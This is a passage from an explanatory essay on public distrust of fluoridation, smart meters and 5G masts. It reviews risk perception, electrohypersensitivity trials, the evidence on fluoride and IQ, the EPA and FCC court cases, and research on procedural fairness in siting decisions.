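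The second of those answers has since become easier to defend. Early studies did report reductions of 50 to 70 percent, but Mazur notes that studies in the 1980s found only 8 to 37 percent among adolescents. Researchers attributed the fall to fluoride from toothpaste, food and drinks. A sceptic whom the survey counted as misinformed in 1977 would have been closer to the later figures than the answer it counted as correct.

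Mazur compares opponents of fluoridation with the campaigners who protested in the 1950s against radioactive fallout from nuclear weapons tests. Both groups objected to the involuntary exposure of whole populations to low doses of something dangerous at high doses, and both blamed distant, misguided leaders for it. Intellectuals treated the fallout protesters with far more respect. The comparison is hard to explain using the psychological studies, because if such arguments were a symptom of alienation in one movement, they should have been a symptom in the other.

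Some of the alienation research holds up. Martin accepted that many opponents probably were irrational, alienated or confused, and fringe groups certainly took part. But the studies don't explain why whole towns voted no, and they give no grounds for treating distrust as a defect in the person who has it.

Martin's alternative was for sociologists to analyse both sides in the same way, whichever was right about the science. This is a good way to study how a dispute unfolds, but it doesn't show whether people were right to distrust officials. That depends on whether the officials' statements were true and whether they had enough evidence to make them.

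### Would a true reassurance help?

Asking whether a true, well-supported reassurance would change a person's view helps to separate distrust from other objections. It works best to ask twice, first about a reassurance from the company and then about the same reassurance from somebody independent.

A customer who only lacks information will accept an answer from either the company or an outsider. A distrustful customer will discount the company's answer but may accept the same answer from an outsider. A conspiracy believer is likely to reject both, because they can assume the outsider is part of the plot. PG&E's explanation of the high bills was largely right, but it took an independent auditor to give customers a reason to believe it. Residents who disbelieve a data center developer's promises about their electricity bills may be in the same position as those customers.

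Reassurance also has to address people's actual worry. *Survey shows smart meter complaints coincided with recent heat waves* (Pleasanton Weekly, 2010) reports that about a dozen people spoke against the meters at the CPUC's meeting on the day the Structure Group's results came out, mostly about health. The auditors had not studied health, so these objections don't show that the speakers were immune to evidence. Assurances of safety will also not win over someone who objects to fluoridation as treatment without consent, even if that person trusts the health department completely.

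A few campaigners do seem unmoved by evidence. John Yiamouyiannis linked fluoridated water to cancer by comparing cities without properly allowing for the ages of their populations. A subcommittee of the US National Research Council found no credible evidence for such a link in 1993, but in 1999 he still said that fluoride "definitely" caused cancer. Mazur found stubbornness among supporters of fluoridation too, including one who mocked opponents for saying that it stained teeth, which it can do.

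Officials can misuse the question if they skip the words "true" and "well-supported". In 1950, officials endorsed fluoridation before their trials were finished. A voter who was unconvinced about its long-term effects that year might have been ignorant, alienated or hostile to science, but might also have noticed that nobody yet had the evidence to settle the matter.

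## Health fears and the evidence behind them

Many people who oppose fluoridated water, smart meters or 5G say that the technology will make them ill. Whether they are right depends largely on the dose, and so on the difference between hazard and risk, which people often confuse. A hazard is something that can cause harm. Risk is the harm to expect at the exposure people actually get. Safety agencies often summarize risk as hazard times exposure. This isn't a literal calculation, but it shows that a hazard poses no risk without exposure. For example, bleach under the sink is a hazard, and the risk depends on whether a toddler can open the cupboard.

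A strong enough radio field burns tissue, and too much fluoride stains and pits teeth and, over many years, weakens bones. These hazards alone do not show whether a phone mast or a glass of tap water is a risk. In 2011 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization (WHO), classed radiofrequency fields as "possibly carcinogenic to humans". That label grades the evidence that something can cause cancer under some conditions, but campaigners have often quoted it as if it estimated how many cancers a phone mast causes.

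### Why people judge unchosen exposure more harshly

The engineer Chauncey Starr compared accident statistics with the benefits of various activities in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He estimated that people accept roughly a thousand times more risk from things they choose, such as skiing, than from things others impose on them. His method assumed that people knew and accepted the risks they lived with. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues instead surveyed members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses, who rated 30 activities and technologies. These respondents too wanted stricter standards for involuntary risks, but familiarity, control and the chance of many deaths at once also affected what they would accept.

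Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) grouped such qualities into two factors. The first, dread, covers risks that seem uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal or unfairly shared. The second covers risks that seem unknown because they are new, cannot be observed or cause harm only later. The more people dreaded something, the riskier they thought it was and the more they wanted the government to regulate it. Radio waves from a new mast are invisible and unfamiliar, and someone else decided to put the mast there, so the waves score high on both factors. Slovic's ratings came from small groups, but surveys in other countries later found a broadly similar pattern.

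Fear of radio exposure can be far out of proportion to the physical dose. A phone held against the head normally delivers far more radio energy to its owner than a mast down the street. The phone also turns its own power up when the nearest antenna is far away, so blocking a mast can increase the exposure of people who use phones nearby. Yet campaigners rarely oppose phones, which their owners choose, benefit from and can put down. Smart meters involve a similar mismatch. PG&E told the California regulator in 2011 that its meters sent an average of about 10,000 pulses a day, a figure opponents quoted, while the company quoted the total transmission time of some 45 seconds.

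The body responds in the same way to two equal exposures, whether or not the person chose them, so it is a mistake to judge the unchosen one more dangerous. But it is reasonable to demand a better justification for a risk that someone else imposes. Health officials who answer only the medical claim often leave this complaint about fairness unresolved, and people then restate it as a fear about health because regulators are more likely to act on that.

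### Testing people who feel ill near masts

Some people report headaches, tiredness, tingling or poor concentration when they are near masts, phones or wireless routers. They often call the condition electrohypersensitivity. Researchers prefer "idiopathic environmental intolerance attributed to electromagnetic fields", which reflects patients' belief about the cause without implying that it is correct. The symptoms are real, but their cause is disputed.

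A provocation study tests whether radio waves cause the symptoms people attribute to them. Volunteers sit in a laboratory while a transmitter is either on or off (the "sham" condition), and report how they feel and whether they think it is on. In a double-blind study, neither the volunteers nor the staff with them know whether it is on. If radio waves cause the symptoms, volunteers should feel worse when the transmitter is on. If expectation causes them, volunteers should feel worse whenever they *think* it is on. Researchers call real symptoms produced by the expectation of harm the nocebo effect.

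James Rubin, Rosa Nieto-Hernandez and Simon Wessely reviewed these experiments in 2010. Across 46 blind or double-blind studies with 1,175 volunteers who considered themselves sensitive, they found no robust evidence that the fields triggered symptoms or that the volunteers could detect them. An earlier version of the review covered 31 of the studies, seven of which had reported some effect. The same researchers tried and failed to repeat two of those results, three more looked like statistical accidents, and the last two contradicted each other.

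Later work has mostly agreed. In *Physiological changes and symptoms associated with short-term exposure to electromagnetic fields*, a 2022 trial, 58 sensitive people and 92 others received signals like those from a phone mast. Symptoms were about as frequent with the signal as without it, and no participant could reliably tell whether it was on. The other participants' hearts beat faster when they thought the signal was on but, oddly, the sensitive group's did not. Belief can therefore affect the body, but the rise in heart rate does not explain the sensitive group's illness.

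Critics of these experiments have some fair points. The 2007 mast study *Does Short-Term Exposure to Mobile Phone Base Station Signals Increase Symptoms* began with 58 sensitive volunteers, but only 44 completed the double-blind tests. That was a dropout rate of 24 percent, compared with 5 percent in the comparison group. If the people who left were those who felt worst, the results would understate any effect. The sensitive volunteers also reported more arousal during a 3G signal, which the researchers attributed to the order of the sessions. Cohen, Carlo and colleagues (2008), in *Sensitivity to Mobile Phone Base Station Signals*, rejected that explanation and argued that the data showed a genuine reaction. Several of them belonged to groups that campaign on radiation, though that does not make the objection wrong. The stronger evidence against it is that later experiments at other laboratories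 did not find a consistent reaction.

Another complaint, made in *The Critical Importance of Molecular Biomarkers and Imaging* (2021), is that laboratories may not have removed every other source of electromagnetic fields. A person who was already reacting to the wiring would feel ill in both conditions. That is possible, but it is hard to reconcile with patients' reports that particular masts or routers set off their symptoms. Short experiments also cannot detect slow effects, but *Electrohypersensitivity*, a 2025 overview, notes that a substantial share of patients report reacting within minutes, which the experiments can test. For exposure over months or years, researchers have only observational studies, which provide weaker evidence but have not linked radio exposure to general symptoms either.

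Schmiedchen, Driessen and Oftedal (2019), in *Methodological limitations in experimental studies on symptom development*, found many flaws that could have produced false results in either direction, but concluded that any physical effect must be very weak or limited to few people. A rare sensitivity could therefore still exist, hidden by group averages. Finding it would require testing the same person repeatedly, and anyone who could reliably detect a hidden transmitter would overturn the present view.

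### What a television warning can do

Evidence that the signal does not cause the symptoms does not show that expectation does. *Symptom Presentation in Idiopathic Environmental Intolerance With Attribution to Electromagnetic Fields* (2018) reanalysed two provocation studies according to what participants believed, and found support for a nocebo effect. But someone who develops a headache during a session may conclude that the transmitter must be on, in which case the symptom came before the belief.

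Michael Witthöft and Rubin got around this problem in 2013 by changing what people expected. They randomly assigned 147 people to watch either a television report on the dangers of WiFi or an unrelated film. Everyone then spent 15 minutes believing they were exposed to a WiFi signal, though there was none. More than half reported symptoms and blamed them on the signal, and two left early because they felt so bad.

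The film's warning made people more worried about electromagnetic fields. It increased symptoms only among people who were already anxious, and anxious people who saw it were also more likely to blame the signal for their symptoms. People who blamed the signal were more likely to decide that they were sensitive to electromagnetic fields if they had seen the film. A lasting condition could plausibly begin this way, but the experiment did not follow anyone long enough to show that it does. The experiment also had no group that sat for 15 minutes without expecting a signal, so some of the symptoms may have been ordinary aches that people notice when asked.

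The result is a problem for anyone who has to warn the public, because a warning about a doubtful danger can make some people ill even if the danger turns out not to exist. That harm can be worth accepting when the danger is real. None of this means the patients are pretending. They need treatment, and removing a mast will help them only if they know it is gone.

### Radio waves and cancer

Cancer takes years to develop, so researchers cannot study it in short experiments. WHO commissioned a series of systematic reviews to update its 1993 assessment of radio waves. Ken Karipidis and colleagues published the main review of cancer in people in 2024, covering 63 studies. People who had used mobile phones were about as likely to have a glioma, a type of brain tumour, as people who had not, with a relative risk of 1.01, where 1 means no difference. Longer use did not raise the risk. The reviewers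 also found no increase in childhood leukaemia or childhood brain tumours near broadcasting antennas and phone masts. They had moderate certainty in these findings, a good grade for studies that cannot assign people to use phones at random.

A second part, published in 2025, covered less-studied cancers, such as adult leukaemia and thyroid cancer. It found no clear increase in risk, but the certainty of the evidence was low or very low.

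The animal evidence is less reassuring. Meike Mevissen and colleagues reviewed 52 animal studies for the same WHO project in 2025, and concluded with high certainty that radio waves increased gliomas and a rare heart tumour in male rats. Much of this rests on a 2018 study by the US National Toxicology Program (NTP), which tests whether substances are toxic. The NTP exposed rats for nine hours a day over two years. At the highest dose, 6 watts per kilogram over the whole body (75 times the public limit), five or six of every 90 males developed the heart tumour, compared with none of the 90 unexposed males. Female rats showed no clear increase, and the exposed males lived longer than the unexposed ones, which nobody has fully explained.

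The 75-fold gap is reassuring but does not settle the question, because an Italian laboratory, the Ramazzini Institute, reported the same rare tumour in male rats at about 0.1 watts per kilogram, close to the public limit. ICNIRP, which sets that limit, judged both rat studies too inconsistent to justify changing it. In 2025, Ronald Melnick, who helped design the American study, and other critics argued that the WHO reviews gave no assurance of safety, partly because of how they combined dissimilar studies.

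Phones and masts are unlikely to cause a large number of cancers, because studies of people would probably have detected them. A small effect after decades of heavy phone use is harder to rule out. Research on the higher frequencies that some 5G equipment uses is also limited. A 2021 review by Karipidis and colleagues found no confirmed harm in 107 laboratory studies of low-level exposure above 6 GHz, but many of the studies were poor. Measured exposure is somewhat reassuring, since Ofcom's highest reading near a British 5G site was 0.039 percent of the exposure limit and less than a hundred-thousandth of the level at which whole-body heating starts to be harmful.

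### Fluoride and children's IQ

Fluoride has a narrower safety margin than smart meters or 5G. Opponents have blamed it for many illnesses, but the evidence has not supported most of their claims, including the one about cancer. The claim that it harms the brain has more support, although mostly at doses above those that waterworks add.

In the late 1980s, Chinese researchers began comparing children in villages with high and low natural fluoride, and usually found lower IQ scores where fluoride was high. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council judged these results consistent enough to justify further research. It also told EPA that the federal maximum of 4 mg/L did not protect people adequately, mainly because of severe damage to teeth and the risk of broken bones, but EPA did not lower the limit.

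NTP then reviewed the evidence on fluoride's effects on the brain. Drafts in 2019 and 2020 called fluoride a presumed hazard to children's mental development, but reviewers from the National Academies said the drafts did not adequately support that conclusion. NTP planned to publish in 2022 but postponed after other federal health agencies objected. The final monograph, published in August 2024, dropped the hazard label and reached a narrower conclusion, with moderate confidence, that exposure above 1.5 mg/L in drinking water is associated with lower IQ in children. The WHO guideline for fluoride in drinking water is also 1.5 mg/L.

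Of the 72 studies of children's IQ in the National Toxicology Program (NTP) monograph, 64 found lower scores among children exposed to more fluoride, including 18 of the 19 that NTP rated high quality. None of those 19 came from the United States, and NTP said it had too little data to determine whether 0.7 mg/L, the level recommended for U.S. drinking water, affects IQ. Headlines saying that a federal agency had linked fluoride to lower IQ could therefore be accurate, as could health officials' replies that it had not done so for American tap water.

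Kyla Taylor and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the monograph, combined 74 studies in a meta-analysis published in *JAMA Pediatrics* in January 2025. Children in the high-fluoride groups scored 0.45 standard deviations below the others, or about 7 IQ points. The association disappeared when the researchers looked only at places with less than 1.5 mg/L of fluoride in the water. But it persisted at low fluoride levels when they measured fluoride in urine, which reflects intake from all sources. Each additional 1 mg/L in urine was associated with a 1.63-point lower IQ.

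Critics focused on the quality of these studies. Taylor and colleagues had themselves rated 52 of the 74 at high risk of bias. Steven Levy, a dental researcher, noted in an accompanying editorial that most came from China and none from the United States, and that a single urine sample is a poor measure of a child's usual fluoride intake. Villages with high fluoride may also differ from others in poverty, schooling or exposure to other pollutants such as arsenic. In an ADA News report on the paper, the American Dental Association said it had seen no peer-reviewed research that would change its support for fluoridation. By contrast, Bruce Lanphear and colleagues called in a second editorial for health authorities to reassess whether people should swallow fluoride at all.

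A few studies did examine doses near those in American tap water. Rivka Green and colleagues (2019) followed mothers and children in six Canadian cities, some with fluoridated water. For each additional 1 mg/L of fluoride in a mother's urine during pregnancy, boys scored about 4.5 IQ points lower at age three or four, while girls showed no difference. An effect found in only one sex could be real or due to chance.

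American evidence since then points the other way. A California health department fact sheet cites a large study in *Science Advances* in which children raised with fluoride at the recommended level did slightly better on mental tests in secondary school. In April 2026 the American Dental Association's *New Studies Reaffirm Fluoride Safety and Benefits* reported further American analyses that found no harm in adolescence or later life. The association promotes fluoridation, so its summary is not neutral, but the studies cover Americans at the recommended dose. A weakness of the *Science Advances* study is that researchers inferred exposure from where children lived and did not measure it in each mother or child. They would probably have detected a loss of several IQ points, but could have missed one that affected only babies in the womb or infants on formula.

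### What the doses mean for one household

An adult who drinks two litres of tap water a day gives a simple way to compare the numbers in this dispute.

| Fluoride in the water | Where the figure comes from | Daily intake from two litres | Compared with 0.7 mg/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 mg/L | Upper end of most natural supplies | 0.4 mg | 0.3 times |
| 0.7 mg/L | US recommendation for fluoridation | 1.4 mg | the same |
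| 1.5 mg/L | NTP's threshold | 3.0 mg | 2.1 times |
| 4.0 mg/L | EPA's legal maximum | 8.0 mg | 5.7 times |

The recommended level is a little under half of NTP's threshold. That margin is narrower than those for radio waves, and people's water intake varies by more than that. Someone working outdoors who drinks 4.3 litres at 0.7 mg/L takes in 3 mg, the same as someone who drinks two litres at the threshold. This does not put the outdoor worker in the harmful range, because the communities in the high-fluoride studies also included heavy drinkers. For people who drink the same amount, fluoride intake at the threshold is still about twice that at the recommended level.

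In the Canadian study, fluoride in pregnant women's urine averaged 0.69 mg/L in fluoridated places and 0.40 in the others. Multiplying the difference of 0.29 by Taylor and colleagues' 1.63 points per mg/L gives an estimated loss of about half an IQ point. The Canadian study's own figures give a loss of 1.3 points for boys and none for girls. These estimates treat all urine measurements as equivalent and assume that the trend in the data continues in a straight line down to low doses, which nobody has established. An estimate based on the water measurements alone would show no loss at 0.7 mg/L. An average loss of half a point would be undetectable in one child but, if real, would matter to a country that exposes most of its children.

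The benefit of fluoridation is also smaller than it used to be. In Cochrane's 2024 review, fluoridated water prevented about 2.1 decayed, missing or filled baby teeth per child in studies from 1975 or earlier. In later studies, when most children already used fluoride toothpaste, the figure was 0.24, and the margin of error included no benefit. The reviewers had little confidence in the modern estimate because it depended on only two studies. ADA News still cites a reduction in tooth decay of at least 25 percent across the population.

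Children who rarely see a dentist or brush their teeth probably avoid more decay than the average of a quarter of a tooth. ASTDD (2024), the association of state dental directors, points to Calgary and Windsor in Canada, which stopped fluoridating and then voted to resume after tooth decay rose. Neither the harm nor the benefit at 0.7 mg/L now looks large, which makes the decision harder than either side usually admits.

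### The case against EPA

In 2016, Food & Water Watch, the Fluoride Action Network and other opponents asked EPA to ban adding fluoride to drinking water under the Toxic Substances Control Act. EPA refused, and they sued. In September 2024, after two trials, Judge Edward Chen of the federal court in northern California ruled that fluoridation at 0.7 mg/L posed an "unreasonable risk" and ordered EPA to respond. He did not find that fluoridated water was certain to cause harm.

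The judge used a safety margin, much as ICNIRP's limits do. He took 4 mg/L as the level at which harm appears, a figure favourable to EPA, and divided it by the agency's usual factor of ten. The result, 0.4 mg/L, is below the 0.7 mg/L in fluoridated water. The method is standard, but it produces strange results for a substance that occurs naturally. Starting from NTP's 1.5 mg/L would give 0.15 mg/L, and some untreated water contains more than that. The law also kept the judge from weighing the benefit to teeth when he decided whether the risk was unreasonable.

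EPA appealed in the last days of the Biden administration, and the Trump administration continued the appeal. Mondaq, a legal news site, reported that the agency still disagreed with Chen's scientific ruling but chose to challenge his procedure instead. On May 21, 2026, the Ninth Circuit vacated his decision on procedural grounds in *Food & Water Watch v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). The appeal judges held that Chen had taken over the case after the first trial. He paused it for a year and a half to wait for new studies and the NTP monograph, then held a second trial even though both sides had agreed that he should lift the pause and decide on the evidence from the first trial alone. In the American system the parties choose the evidence, and the judges thought Chen had gone far beyond his role.

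The appeal court sent the case back to Chen without deciding whether 0.7 mg/L is safe. It told him to rule only on the record of the first trial, held in 2020, and to reconsider whether the plaintiffs had the right to sue. Chen must judge the risk without the 2024 monograph, and also without the newer American studies that count against the plaintiffs, so his next ruling will be a poor guide to the current science whichever side wins. The plaintiffs asked the Ninth Circuit to clarify what evidence on the right to sue he may consider. The Supreme Court docket for *Food & Water Watch v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) shows that they were given until October 18, 2026 to seek review there.

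### Government reviews since 2025

EPA's legal maximum for fluoride applies to natural as well as added fluoride. In July 2024, a month before NTP published its monograph, EPA decided not to revise that maximum. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Is Fluoride the Only Chemical Trump's EPA Will Strictly Regulate?* notes that EPA did so without considering the monograph. The next review was not due until 2030, but in April 2025, while fighting Chen's order, EPA announced that it would look at the new evidence early.

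EPA's *Fluoride Toxicity Assessment Protocol*, published on August 3, 2026, sets out how the agency will review fluoride's toxicity. Staff will assess two effects in children, harm to brain development and dental fluorosis, the staining and pitting of enamel. They will estimate how much fluoride causes each effect and derive a level at which harm is unlikely. Outside experts and the public will then be able to comment on a draft, which EPA had not released by the start of December 2026. The review will not consider fluoride's benefits, as a timeline from the American Student Dental Association notes. That is normal for a toxicity study, but it becomes a problem if a town council treats the result as a complete assessment of fluoridation.

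Fortune (2025) reported that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. planned to tell CDC to stop recommending fluoridation. In its August release, published by Water Online as *EPA Hits Key Milestone In Expedited Review Of Fluoride* (2026), EPA promises not to prejudge the outcome, but Kennedy's position gives parents who support fluoridation the kind of reason to doubt the process that opponents had in the past. CDC has not formally withdrawn its advice, and the release still gives 0.7 mg/L as the level CDC recommends. The Food and Drug Administration moved in October 2025 to restrict prescription fluoride supplements for children under three, according to IADR's *Fluoride Policy Tracker* (2026), and by then Utah and Florida had stopped their towns from adding fluoride to water.

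### Being wrong about the dose and right about the question

The evidence that fluoride lowers children's IQ is strongest at doses at least twice as high as those in American tap water, so campaigners who say that this water is making children less intelligent go beyond the evidence. They are right, however, that officials stopped asking too soon. The people whom the 1977 survey marked wrong on fluoride's long-term effects were correct about the state of the research, because hardly anyone had then studied its effect on children's IQ.

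Tom Frieden, who ran the CDC when the government lowered the recommended fluoride level in drinking water to 0.7 milligrams per liter, told Fortune (2024) that fluoride prevents cavities and that its effect on the brain is "a legitimate question". Officials who say both things are less open to criticism when new evidence arrives than officials who have only said that fluoride is safe.

WHO commissioned new reviews of radio waves, and the studies of people were mostly reassuring, so reopening the question did little to help those who had asked for it. The sweeping version of the official position held up badly. A PG&E executive who posted under a false name said that decades of research had found no biological effects from radio waves. The narrower claim, that researchers had found no confirmed harm below the limits, has survived, although the rat studies leave some doubt. Health claims about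 data centers or chatbots deserve the same two checks, on the dose and on whether anyone independent has studied the question.

Closing the question early was also bad for people who were not part of the dispute. About 1.9 million Americans drink from public supplies with at least 1.5 mg/L of natural fluoride, and the evidence of harm is strongest for their children. Many of these people live in places that never voted on fluoridation. Lowering the federal maximum would help these families, whereas banning added fluoride would not. A National Research Council committee told the EPA in 2006 that the existing maximum was too high.

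## Complaints about not being consulted

People who complain about not being consulted object to how a decision was made, whatever the decision was. A resident can accept the radio exposure limits and trust the phone company, yet still be furious that she first heard about a new phone mast from the crew digging its foundations. Common causes are short notice, public meetings held after the company has signed the contract, and laws that let officials hear objections but not act on them. Neighbours of planned data centers make the same complaint when developers negotiate in secret or a state overrides the county.

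Someone who objects only to a 5G mast itself would be content if the council refused it after a poorly run hearing. Someone who objects to how the council consulted might welcome the refusal and still want a proper hearing next time. New Health New Zealand's objection to fluoridation in South Taranaki was about the outcome, since the council consulted the public and the group sued anyway. In practice the two complaints are hard to separate, because the losing side has good reason to stress procedure. Courts will overturn a decision that officials reached improperly but seldom one that is merely unpopular.

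A NIMBY ("not in my backyard") objector accepts a facility anywhere but nearby. Such a person might want a good phone signal but not a mast on their own street. Officials often use the label for all local opposition. Derek Bell, Tim Gray and Claire Haggett questioned that habit in *The 'Social Gap' in Wind Farm Siting Decisions* (2005). About 80 percent of the British public supported wind power, yet developers had brought only a quarter of the contracted capacity into use. Selfishness could explain the gap, but so could a small group of opponents dominating local planning, or supporters whose approval always depended on conditions such as protecting certain landscapes. Moving the site might satisfy a NIMBY objector, but it wouldn't satisfy a resident who objects to how the company chose it. Most anti-5G campaigners don't fit the label either, because they oppose the masts everywhere.

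### How much a fair process helps

Psychologists studying procedural justice have found that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when the process seems fair. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker staged mock legal disputes in the 1970s, and winners and losers alike thought a procedure fairer if their own side controlled the presentation of its evidence.

Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990) tested whether people value a hearing only because it might change the result. Students in their experiment had to meet a work goal. Some could give their views before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but even those who spoke too late to change anything rated it fairer than those who had no say did. People apparently value being heard for its own sake. Unfortunately, this also means a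 company can gain some goodwill from a consultation that cannot alter its plans.

The best evidence on real siting decisions comes from wind power. *Reconsidering barriers to wind power projects* (Jeremy Firestone, Ben Hoen and colleagues, 2018) used a survey of 1,705 Americans who lived within 8 kilometres of a wind project, covering more than 600 projects. It concentrated on residents who had known about their project before construction. These residents were more likely to call the planning process fair if they had had a say, if the community could influence the result and, most of all, if the developer had been open. Residents who reported an open developer and some influence also liked the project better, even after the researchers allowed for how the turbines looked and sounded.

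The survey took place after construction, however, so residents who had come to like their turbines may have remembered the planning more kindly. Ulf Liebe, Anna Bartczak and Jürgen Meyerhoff (2017) avoided this problem with an experiment in Germany and Poland that varied the descriptions of proposed turbines. Respondents were more willing to accept turbines near their homes if residents could take part in the decision. The turbines were hypothetical, so the experiment cannot show how people behave when construction begins.

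Peter Esaiasson and colleagues (2019) are more sceptical. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* reports a large set of experiments, some with invented scenarios and some with real decisions. Fair procedures made people more accepting, but getting the result they wanted mattered far more. A fair hearing will therefore soften some opposition to a mast, but it will not turn most opponents into supporters.

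### Masts under American law

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 left American towns in charge of where masts go, within limits. A town must treat competing companies reasonably, decide within a reasonable time and give written reasons, backed by evidence, for a refusal. It may not block service altogether or refuse a mast over radio emissions that are within federal limits. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reads the ban on emissions-based refusals as covering decisions based "directly or indirectly" on the effects of radio waves.

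Residents who bring health worries to a council are told that it has little power to act on them. In *Can the City regulate radio frequency emission levels from wireless antennas?*, the City of Chino Hills, California, answers no and adds that it can only require applicants to show that they meet the federal standard. A statement posted by LA County Planning (2022) explains that federal law limits how far local government can address residents' concerns.

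5G made these disputes more frequent because its small antennas, called small cells, often go on utility poles in residential streets. The journalist Shepardson reported that FCC commissioners expected the country to need as many as 800,000 of them over a decade. Phone companies complained that towns charged too much and took too long to approve them, and in 2018 the FCC issued orders that tightened the limits on local governments' authority. Dozens of local governments sued, but the Ninth Circuit upheld most of the rules in *City of Portland v. United States* (2020).

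| Subject | What the FCC ordered in 2018 | What the court decided in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | Towns have 60 days to decide on antennas for existing structures and 90 days for others, down from 90 and 150; the deadlines cover every permit, not only zoning | Upheld |
| Fees | Towns may charge only their reasonable costs; the FCC presumes that fees below $500 per application and $270 a year are lawful | Upheld, by two votes to one |
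| Appearance | Rules must be reasonable, no more burdensome than those for other infrastructure, and objective, and towns must publish them in advance | Struck down "no more burdensome" and "objective"; upheld "reasonable" |
| Moratoria (temporary official halts) | Towns may not impose halts that effectively prohibit 5G | Upheld |

The ruling left towns some discretion over the appearance of antennas. The judges accepted that a town could want them to suit the character of a neighbourhood, even though nobody can define that objectively. Towns also kept a little leverage over timing, because a company still had to go to court if a town missed a deadline, rather than getting the automatic approval that phone companies had asked for.

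### The FCC's unanswered questions

The 1996 Act in effect leaves the FCC, not towns, to decide for everyone whether radio waves are safe. In *Environmental Health Trust v. Federal Communications Commission* (2021), the D.C. Circuit examined how well the FCC had done this.

In 2013 the FCC asked the public whether its limits on exposure to radio waves, which dated from 1996, were still adequate. It received comments from doctors, scientists, the American Academy of Pediatrics, the cities of Boston and Philadelphia, and hundreds of people who believed that radio waves had made them or their relatives ill. In December 2019 it closed the inquiry without changing the limits. For health effects other than cancer, it relied mainly on short statements from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the evidence as a whole showed no harm.

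Two of the three judges ruled that this was not an explanation. The FDA had not said why it discounted the studies that commenters sent in, so the FCC could not justify its decision by repeating the FDA's conclusion. The FCC had also ignored a letter from the Department of the Interior about migratory birds. The court ordered the FCC to explain why its limits were adequate and to address children, long-term exposure and the environment. But the judges found its answer on cancer sufficient and took "no position in the scientific debate".

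Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the main point. She thought the FCC could reasonably rely on the agency Congress had charged with protecting people from such radiation. Her colleagues had cited five research articles from a record of more than 10,500 pages, and she judged all five too tentative to undermine the limits. She may well be right about the studies. The majority allowed that there might be good reasons to dismiss them, but objected that the FCC had not given any.

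The challengers had also argued from bodily autonomy and informed consent, but the court would not consider this because they had not clearly raised it with the FCC. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Divided D.C. Circuit Remands FCC Retention of 1996 RF Limits* (2021) stresses that the judges did not find wireless devices unsafe. The law firm had represented the tower industry in the Portland case, but its reading is correct, and campaigners who cite the ruling as proof of harm are mistaken. The ruling does support the complaint about consultation, because towns had been sending worried residents to the FCC, which had not properly answered them. It left the 1996 limits in force, so towns still could not consider health when deciding whether to approve a mast.

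### Britain and Brussels

British residents had a similar complaint before 5G. In 2000, after holding public meetings around the country, an expert group chaired by the biologist William Stewart reported to the government on mobile phones and health. It found no general risk to people living near masts, but accepted that a mast could harm their well-being indirectly, partly because residents felt that nobody had listened to them. At the time, companies could put up masts shorter than 15 metres without a full planning application. The group recommended ending this exemption, but the government kept a simplified procedure.

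In England today, national rules permit many masts in advance, though the council has 56 days to object to a mast's siting or appearance. If it misses the deadline, the company can build. National planning policy tells councils to decide "on planning grounds only", and not to question the need for the network or set health limits different from ICNIRP's. Operators have promised in a code of practice to consult residents before applying. Residents can therefore be consulted about a mast even though the council has no power to act on their main worry.

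Brussels allowed its officials to consider health. The region's exposure limit was 6 volts per metre, while ICNIRP's guideline for the same frequency was about 41. Power rises with the square of the field strength, so Brussels allowed about a fiftieth of the power. In spring 2019 Céline Fremault, the region's environment minister, said the people of Brussels were not guinea pigs and halted a planned 5G pilot because she could not be sure that the new antennas would respect the limit.

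Two years later the regional parliament set up a committee of 45 randomly chosen residents and 15 of its own members to discuss how to introduce 5G. The committee made 43 recommendations, and in 2023 the region raised its outdoor limit to about 14.5 volts per metre, which still allows only about an eighth of the power that ICNIRP does. Residents got a real say, but phone companies waited about four years for the higher limit. The strict limit predated 5G, so public pressure in 2019 was not the only cause of the delay.

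### Where the objections go

A rule that excludes health concerns does not reduce them. Residents may instead object to a mast on grounds the law accepts, or give up on official procedures.

There is reasonable evidence that opponents shift their objections to other grounds. *Objection to proposed mast on Regents Park Road*, a document sent to Camden Council in London about an 18-metre mast, begins with the mast's looks, the leafy street and the value of nearby homes. It then describes radio waves as a "toxic effluent" under pollution law, calls the mast an unacceptable use of land and cites the council's public health duties. Most of the first half is about health, rephrased in terms a planning officer can consider. The document does not hide its purpose, and it is only one case.

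American law gives residents more reason to conceal their fears about radio waves, because a city's refusal to allow an antenna can be challenged if it rests even indirectly on those fears. In a 2003 case from Carlsbad, California, a federal court refused to consider concerns about house prices that were based on buyers' fear of radio waves. A well-advised resident would therefore object only to the antenna's effect on the view.

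The FCC believes that towns behave this way too. In 2018 it argued that a town that applied stricter appearance rules to small cells than to other equipment was using those rules as a pretext. It also extended its deadlines to building, electrical and road permits so that a town could not approve the zoning and then stall the rest. The Ninth Circuit accepted the concern about delay but would not presume that stricter rules were a pretext, since small cells differ physically from other equipment and a town may have honest reasons to treat them differently. In 2025 the FCC's chairman complained that some authorities had found "new tactics" for stalling construction. The FCC wants more power over towns, so its account is not neutral. It is also hard to tell from a dispute over paint colour whether the town cares about paint or about radio waves.

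The evidence that people leave official channels is weaker. *Why have anti-5G campaigns been so successful?* (Sims, 2021) analysed messages from four anti-5G groups and identified eight emotional themes, including undemocratic, secretive decision-making. PolicyTracker's *Anti-5G messages and how they evoke emotional themes* includes the slogan "Community authority is being overruled at every level" and a complaint that the British government was discouraging councils from banning masts on health grounds. Campaigns did use preemption to recruit people, but it was one theme among several, alongside children, bees and "Big Tech", and the analysis cannot show which themes persuaded anyone.

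Some opponents went to court, an official channel but a slow and expensive one. A group in Santa Fe, New Mexico, challenged the 1996 clause. Prelogar, Boynton and colleagues (2022), in *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, urged the Supreme Court not to hear the case, and the Court declined it. Others turned to English town councils, which have little formal power and do not decide planning applications. The councils of Totnes, Glastonbury and Frome opposed 5G trials. Jackman, in *The fightback against the 5G conspiracy theorists*, cites press reports that the government planned to forbid councils from blocking trials over safety claims it considered unfounded.

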